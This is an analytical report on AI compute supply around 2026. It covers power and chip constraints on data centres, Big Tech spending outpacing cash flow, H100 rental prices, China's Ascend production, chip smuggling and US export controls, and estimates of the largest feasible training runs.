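Patel argues that chips are now a tighter limit than power because a buyer in a hurry can get power by paying more. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient gas plants, cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and only three companies make their turbines. But other firms sell converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment that together have hundreds of gigawatts of data-centre orders. He expects about half of the data-centre capacity added towards the end of the decade to have its own generators.

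Patel thinks buyers could pay as much as $3,500 per kilowatt. For a one-gigawatt site with 30 to 70 percent excess capacity, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt would add $2.6 to $3.4 billion, or 5 to 7 percent of the cost of the site. A gigawatt of compute rents for $10 to $13 billion a year, so the extra spending is worthwhile if it gets the site running four months sooner. The price of electricity matters even less. Patel estimates that doubling it would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

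The existing grid could also supply more power. Utilities size it to meet demand on a few very hot days, and Patel estimates that using batteries and backup plants at those times would free about 20 percent of its capacity, or 200 gigawatts. He admits that the regulation would be difficult.

The IEA is more cautious and expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of such projects there have started clearing land or building. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, so on-site plants may not be faster than the grid for large numbers of sites. If the United States kept adding 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year and half of it had its own generators, it would need 40 gigawatts of on-site supply from 2027 to 2030, well above the IEA's range. Patel is counting orders, some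 of which buyers will cancel or receive late, so the IEA's figure is the better guide to what is under construction.

Recent data show some delays but no general shortage of sites. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital expenditure from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Patel mentioned delays at CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius, Amazon and Google in March. Abilene seems to be on time. In Epoch AI's June data, it was due to reach a million H100e on 1 November, and its 824 megawatts are enough for about 410,000 B300s at 2 kilowatts each, or just over a million H100e.

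The totals are also close. The chips sold in 2026 need about 26 gigawatts of site power by the earlier estimate, and American sites would need about 19 gigawatts of that at the country's 72 percent share. Patel's 20 gigawatts of IT capacity would be enough, with a small margin for delays.

The continued use of old chips is further evidence that chips are the tighter limit. A megawatt supports about twice as much compute with B300s as with H100s, and six times as much with Rubin GPUs. If power were scarce and new chips plentiful, owners would be removing their H100s to make room. Instead, AI companies have been signing new two- and three-year leases for them. (This evidence is imperfect, because a hall built for H100s may need new cooling before it can hold newer racks.)

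Chip supply was probably the main limit worldwide in 2026. Power and construction were the limit for buyers whose sites were late or in regions with slow grid connections, and for those who wanted several gigawatts in one place. Power and construction could become the main limit worldwide later. If half of all EUV passes went to AI in 2030, chipmakers could produce 103 gigawatts of new chips a year, based on Patel's figures, and no current projection of electricity supply for data centres comes close to that.

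### Official projections of electricity use

The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The 2030 figure is about 3 percent of the world's electricity and equals an average draw of 108 gigawatts, up from 55 in 2025. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* forecast 945 TWh for 2030 when it was published in 2025. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the forecast to about 1,000 TWh.

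The IEA kept its projection almost unchanged despite booming investment because it expects shortages to hold back construction. These include shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing by an average of about 25 percent a year, compared with 50 percent in 2025.

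That slowdown is hard to reconcile with chip sales. Data centres use only part of their rated capacity on average. Epoch AI's 2024 study puts the share at 60 percent for customers of Dominion, a Virginia utility, while experts consulted for the study estimated 40 to 50 percent.

| Average use of capacity | Electricity for 26 GW of new sites |
|---|---|
| 40% | 91 TWh a year |
| 50% | 114 TWh a year |
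| 60% | 137 TWh a year |

The IEA's projection implies an average increase of 93 TWh a year for all data centres, or 103 TWh with the newer total. The chips sold in 2026 alone could account for all of that. The projection therefore leaves little or no room for annual chip sales, measured in gigawatts, to grow after 2026 unless owners retire many older machines. If chip production expands as planned, either electricity use will exceed the projection or many chips will go unused until power is available.

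### Spending more than the business brings in

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital expenditure of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, which includes some leased equipment. In January, the planned total was about $640 billion. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

The estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt comes from dividing roughly $1 trillion of spending across the whole supply chain by the 20 gigawatts Patel expected in the United States. It is rough because some of the money pays for later years, such as Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. But component prices give a similar result. At the $72,000 that Matsuoka assumes for a Rubin GPU, 400,000 of them cost $29 billion. Alphabet spends about 65 percent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking, and the same share of $50 billion would be $32.5 billion.

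In June, Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of these four companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Since 2023, capital expenditure had grown about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow 23 percent. Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of the year, the five companies had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Their capital expenditure had not exceeded their operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

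The difference between operating cash flow and capital expenditure is free cash flow. The quarterly figures below come from 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | 2026 capital expenditure | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | –$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion | Q1 2027 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | Q3 2028 |
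| Meta | $135–145 billion | –$2.1 billion | Q3 2027 |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trends suggested. Alphabet's figure for the quarter somewhat overstates the effect of construction, because the company also paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs for sale.

The five companies have filled the gap partly by cutting share buybacks, which fell 83 percent to a combined $13.6 billion in nine months. Alphabet raised about $12 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Leasing lets a company use a site without paying for its construction up front. Meta is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Commitments to future spending can be larger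 than a year's capital expenditure. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started.

A shortage of money did not stop the build-out in 2026. The five companies' shortfall was $14 billion, about 2.5 percent of what they spent. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers.

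The shortfall would grow quickly if both trends continued. The next table scales the nine-month totals up to a full year and applies Epoch AI's growth rates.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $740 billion | $1,260 billion | $2,150 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $720 billion | $890 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Shortfall | $20 billion | $370 billion | $1,050 billion |

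Investors would have to provide over a trillion dollars in 2028 alone. They are already less patient, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent the day after it reported results. S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by about 2029. For them to recover by then, capital expenditure would have to grow much more slowly than 70 percent a year, or cash flow much faster than 23 percent.

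### What H100 rents reveal

Rental prices show how much buyers value compute that is already running. Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the server, the building, power and staff. The market price in 2024 was about $2. If newer chips had become plentiful, their better performance for the money should have lowered the price to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, Patel has seen AI laboratories sign two- and three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour.

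The table compares both cases for an owner who rents out an H100 for five years. The $0.50 in the last year is an assumption.

| Year | New chips plentiful | New chips scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| 4 | $0.70 | $2.40 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $2.40 |
| Average | $1.24 | $2.24 |

At a cost of $1.40, the owner loses 11 percent of the investment in one case and earns 60 percent on it in the other.

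These prices also bear on a dispute about how quickly owners should write off their chips. The investor Michael Burry argues that GPUs last three years or less, while Alphabet writes off servers over six. If $1.20 of the $1.40 hourly cost is upfront spending and the rest is running costs, the total falls to $1.20 an hour over six years and rises to $2.20 over three. A rent of $2.40 would cover even the three-year cost. But Patel doesn't name the laboratories or say how many contracts reached that price, and a contract signed during a shortage is weak evidence of rents after 2028.

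High rents alone can't settle whether chips or power are scarcer, since a rented H100 comes with both.

### Too many data centres or too few

People fear overbuilding mainly because the spending depends on few customers and the commitments last so long. Patel says Anthropic and OpenAI are the biggest customers of the companies adding capacity, and expected each to use five gigawatts or more by the end of 2026. At $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, each would owe at least $50 to $65 billion annually. In late 2025, lenders and shareholders doubted that OpenAI could pay for what it had ordered, and the shares of Oracle and CoreWeave fell until OpenAI raised $110 billion. S&P lists overcapacity among the risks it is watching. Owners could also have to write down their chips early if newer ones arrive faster than expected.

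Those who see a shortage point to rising sales. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for another $677 billion of commercial services, and the company spent less than planned in the quarter only because sites were late.

A rough comparison of revenue with new capacity supports the shortage case for now. The three cloud businesses together took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. The earlier extrapolation, with a three-month installation delay, implies that the compute in operation worldwide grew from about 12 million to 33 million H100e over that year. The added compute amounts to about 17 gigawatts if the new chips were B300s, and would rent for $170 to $220 billion a year.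 The two sums are close, even though companies such as Meta use much of the new compute themselves rather than renting it out. The match is only approximate, because the cloud figures also include ordinary computing and Google's sales of TPU hardware.

The 26 gigawatts of chips sold in 2026 would have to earn $260 to $340 billion a year, so revenue from AI compute would need to grow by about one and a half times the increase that the past year's new capacity required. If it doesn't, rents for compute should fall first, because companies can stop renewing short contracts long before they can cancel a data centre.

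## China's chip production and access to foreign chips

Chinese AI developers have plenty of data centre capacity but too few chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. China thus has 43 percent as much data centre capacity as the United States, but customs data suggest that it has only about a seventh as much AI compute. US export controls explain much of the difference, because they restrict Chinese firms' access to foreign chips and to the memory and machines needed to make their own.

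### Making processors without EUV

China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with several DUV exposures per layer. The extra exposures take time and can introduce errors. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the N3 version that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser, and Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030.

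Lower yields cost SMIC more than lower density does, especially on large dies. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially with area. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, which implies:

working share = 0.7^(die area ÷ 137 mm²)

The dies per wafer below come from a standard geometric approximation.

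| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Working share | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips, and both models in the table use two dies. A wafer would provide about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Real yields may be better, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a die. These numbers help explain why Huawei made the dies of its 2026 chip smaller. They also fit SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which says that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

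The smaller dies make Huawei's chip slow. The Ascend 950 equals 0.5 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, and the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, mostly by fitting more silicon into each package. Chinese firms are good at packaging, but bigger packages fail more often. Huawei also connects more chips, up to 8,192 in one system, although distant chips share slower links.

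After that, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, which stacks one processor die on another. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. At the defect rate assumed above, about half of two-die stacks of phone processors would work, compared with only 1 or 2 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies.

### From memory to finished Ascend chips

The number of chips Huawei can finish follows the same rule as for other designers:

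output = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ 2) and (gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per chip), × packaging yield

Epoch AI treats memory as the smaller term. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect. The next table reproduces the calculation of how many stacks remained for 2026.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
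| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's assumed share, 80% | 166 million GB |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, at 80% packaging yield | 122 million GB |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 million GB |
| 910Cs it can supply, at 128 GB each and 80% yield | 280,000 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled in 2025 may have saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips, though Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. The estimate is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

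China's own HBM comes mainly from the memory maker CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Because capacity grows gradually and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, only about 100,000 wafers contribute to chips completed in 2026. With most of that supply, Huawei could make 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. This implies roughly 340 gigabytes of usable HBM per wafer, half the density assumed for illustration in the memory section, which suggests that yields are still low.

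Huawei has also designed a chip to work around the shortage. The 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950, probably uses a slower kind of DRAM that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR is meant for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the output.

| 2026 production | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
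| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

The H100e column shows the number of chips multiplied by 0.5 for the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C. The 910C figure is based on 16-bit performance because the chip has no native 8-bit mode. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. About two fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026 depends on foreign memory.

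### How well the estimates agree

For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI's Huawei sales figures draw on other analysts' counts. If the remaining chips in SemiAnalysis' projection were 910Bs and the packaging yield were 80 percent, the total would require about 117 million gigabytes of HBM. Huawei's share of the stockpile held 166 million gigabytes, which is enough for the higher counts but doesn't prove them.

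The Commerce Department's estimate for the same year was a quarter as high, at 200,000, and probably leaves out chips with foreign parts. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer and a 70 percent yield, that purchase would provide enough dies for 1.4 million 910Cs. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore a poor measure of how many chips SMIC can make.

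Epoch AI's total for 2026 matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. But half of that total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned, so the two figures may share a source inside the company. The split between chip models is also less certain. Epoch AI's sales data put cumulative 910C sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, while the memory calculation has only 610,000 made by the end of 2025. Both can be right only if Huawei sold nearly 300,000 in one quarter, two thirds of what the memory calculation allows for all of 2026.

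### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a customs analysis that puts the American share of compute since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe, uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners. It puts China's current share at about 5 percent measured in H100 equivalents and 11.5 percent measured in gigawatts.

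The gap between 5 and 11.5 percent arises because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. China's compute per gigawatt, relative to the rest of the world's, is:

(5 ÷ 11.5) ÷ (95 ÷ 88.5) = 0.41

A gigawatt of AI capacity in China therefore provides about 40 percent as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of AI capacity in gigawatts will rise to about 15 percent by 2031. If its relative efficiency stayed the same, its share of compute in H100e would be less than 7 percent.

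Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between the 5 and 10 percent shares, which are both measured in compute. Records of known owners leave out chips that enter China illegally, while Chinese customs records can include them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all compute in China. That is 3.3 percent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then, which would account for most of the gap. None of these shares includes the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

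### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one example of the efficiency gap. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify and measure the cooling equipment on its roofs, since cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment a building can hold (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapour suggested that three of the buildings were running.

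Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry for the site, assumes that servers fill about 76 percent of the racks, which gives the three buildings 170 megawatts of IT power. It infers which chip models were installed from chip sales four months before each building opened. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

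Horinger's estimated compute is 7 percent of that at Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, although Horinger uses 18 percent as much IT power. The upper end of the interval would be about 12 percent. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but China's data centres are poorly documented, and their search may have missed some.

Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a fifth AI building opens with Ascend 950s. Power would double, but compute would grow by only about three quarters. The new building would provide around 275 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with 476 on the campus today, partly because the 950 has a lower H100e rating than the 910C. That rating does not count the 4-bit mode added in the 950. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100e at Hyperion by then, 26 times as much.

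### Licences, smuggling and rented chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. In December 2025 it allowed sales of the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's estimated output supports that comparison, since three million H200s count as 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). But Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, so the licences have hardly changed supply.

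Smuggling has brought in far more. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $25,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would cover at most 128,000 chips, a fifth of the median smuggling estimate. Either the rest took other routes or the median is too high.

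Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 0.9 million H100e if the chips were all H100s and 1.9 million if they were all B300s, so the estimate fits the upper half of Epoch AI's range. Their public evidence includes a mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese trade records, but they acknowledge that the customs category also covers ordinary servers. Because the servers' average prices were $350,000 to $450,000, they infer that many contain AI chips.

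Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented capacity to Alibaba and others. Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

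ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast from the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies would rent about 1 million H100e abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald thinks rented and smuggled chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The other estimates imply a similar share. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and Huawei is adding 0.9 million in 2026. The 1 million rented abroad bring the total to 3.9 million, and smuggled and rented chips make up 43 percent of it.

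### The November 2026 rule

The forecast of 2.8 million came out in October, before a US rule took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

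According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and a Rubin GPU scores 140,000. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s or 86 Rubin GPUs, little more than one Rubin rack. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across connected sites.

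Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies with US headquarters. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, before the deadline, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

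Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Losing half its total compute would roughly double the time between releases if Moonshot kept its plans unchanged. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported in July that the company had already stopped accepting new subscriptions for lack of compute. The longer delay is a forecast, and it depends on how many licences the US government grants.

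### Do controls delay China or push it to build its own?

Supporters of controls point to the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Opponents reply that controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported in 2025 that Nvidia had sold no H20s in China for a quarter, and cited a Huawei executive's view that Chinese firms had largely overcome the restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones.

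The two sides are partly arguing about different controls. Limits on HBM and lithography machines reduce what Chinese factories can make, while limits on finished foreign chips increase demand for what they do make. But Huawei already has enough demand, and more orders won't increase the supply of HBM next year. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company can't satisfy even its Chinese customers.

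A guaranteed market could still matter in the longer term by funding new fabs and improving Huawei's software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If more developers have to use Ascend, they will find and fix such problems sooner. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September, but they still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up.

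Even the estimates that supporters of controls rely on imply fast growth. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would grow eightfold, from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's would roughly quadruple. The gap would shrink from about 200-fold to 100-fold. If it kept halving every two years, closing it would take another 13 years. Epoch AI also estimated an optimistic case for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

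The evidence suggests that controls will hold back China's total compute for at least the next few years, because domestic production can't grow fast enough to replace the compute they take away. In the forecast made before the November rule, rented chips alone would have provided 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, nearly three times what Huawei is expected to produce in 2028 with Chinese HBM. The outlook for the 2030s is much less certain.

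CXMT's HBM production will be the most informative measure of how fast China's domestic supply is growing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. If CXMT reaches those levels early, or produces well over 340 gigabytes of usable HBM per wafer, domestic supply is growing faster than in the pessimistic estimates. As memory becomes less scarce, SMIC's output of working Ascend dies will matter more. Fast growth wouldn't prove that export controls caused it, because the worldwide memory shortage also gives CXMT a reason to expand.

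Huawei's 2027 output will be an earlier test, because the stockpile of foreign HBM should be gone by then. Chinese-made memory is enough for about 500,000 H100e of Ascend chips in 2026. If Huawei makes more than 880,000 H100e in 2027 without smuggled memory, Chinese suppliers will have replaced the stockpiled memory within a year. If output falls back towards 500,000, the controls on HBM will have reduced China's chip production as well as its imports.

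## From world chip supply to the largest training run

Turning a forecast of chip production into a forecast of AI training takes several more steps. Developers share the world's chips, use some of theirs to serve users, and never get the full rated speed out of the rest. The compute in one training run is:

training FLOP = world stock × developer's share × fraction used for one run × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

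Suppose the world has 100 million H100e, and one developer uses its 20 percent share entirely for a single run of 300 days. At an H100's 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 percent utilisation, the result is:

100,000,000 × 0.2 × 1 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (300 × 86,400) = 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP

That is about 10,000 times the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have 100 million H100e in operation around the end of 2027.

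| Change to the example | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^29 |
| 42 million H100e, the extrapolated operating stock at the end of 2026 | 8.7 × 10^28 |
| 10% share | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 40% share | 4.1 × 10^29 |
| Half the developer's chips | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.1 × 10^29 |
| 20% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 100 days | 6.9 × 10^28 |
| 10% share, half the chips, 20% utilisation and 100 days | 8.6 × 10^27 |

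None of the assumptions in the last row is extreme, but together they make the run 24 times smaller. If the whole stock were Rubin GPUs, the example run would also shrink by more than half unless the developer trained in 8-bit, because Rubin's 16-bit speed is low relative to its H100e rating.

### Epoch AI's 2024 derivation

In its 2024 study of the power available for training, Epoch AI also estimated how large a training run chip production would allow in 2030. Packaging and HBM were the inputs in shortest supply at the time, and both were expanding by 30 to 100 percent a year, so Epoch AI assumed the same growth for AI chips. It also assumed that each year's chips would be 44 percent faster than the previous year's. Under these assumptions, the total computing power of the chips produced each year is 1.9 to 2.9 times that of the year before.

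Epoch AI estimated a single developer's share of the world's AI chips from who owned them at the start of 2024. Google had the most, roughly a third of a world stock equivalent to 1.5 to 3.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 40 percent for the share. It then assumed that about 80 percent of a developer's compute would go to training, because serving users takes about as much compute as training took the year before. If training compute grows fourfold a year, training therefore uses four times as much as serving users. Combining the two estimates, Epoch AI put the largest run at 26 percent of the world's AI chips, with a range of 16 to 40 percent.

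A simplified version of the calculation starts with 2.5 million H100e and adds 2 million in 2024, in line with the study's figures.

| Growth in number of chips | Growth in compute produced | World stock, end of 2030 | 26% for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.9-fold | 185 million H100e | 48 million |
| 60% a year | 2.3-fold | 530 million H100e | 138 million |
| 100% a year | 2.9-fold | 1,750 million H100e | 455 million |

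Stopping at the end of 2029 would lower the middle result to 60 million H100e. Epoch AI's own simulation gave a median of 100 million and a range of 20 to 400 million. These figures are for a single training run, whereas the 100 million in the opening example was the world's entire stock.

Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months. At 40 percent utilisation, 100 million H100e, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, would reach the study's median of 9 × 10^29 FLOP in 130 days. The full range was 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

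In the study's main estimate, AI chips get about 20 percent of leading-edge wafers. In an upper case, TSMC devotes all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to AI chips from 2024 on, with enough packaging and memory for all of them, and the largest training run uses between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI thought Nvidia might eventually outbid Apple, which had taken about 90 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023, but it left this possibility out of its main estimate. AI chips have since taken over most of TSMC's 3-nanometre production.

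The assumed growth in chip output has held up well, since sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year. But the assumed starting level was too low, as the middle row of the table implies 9 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million. The assumptions about the share of the supply that one run can get look less secure than the growth assumption.

### What each developer has

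Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave estimates for five developers. The last column below divides those estimates by the 16 million.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
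|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million H100e were running, and OpenAI's share rises to 15 percent.

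OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this power to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity held the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. OpenAI's spending supports the result. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, enough to rent 930,000 H100s for the whole year at $2 an hour. A fleet that grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million over the year would have averaged about 900,000.

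The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many Amazon and Google chips that cost less than Nvidia's. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

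The 2024 study treated the largest owner of AI compute as if it were the largest developer. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business and part of the rest to its other products. By the newer estimates, the leading developer had 11 to 15 percent of the compute in operation, near the bottom of the study's range.

### Final runs, experiments and serving users

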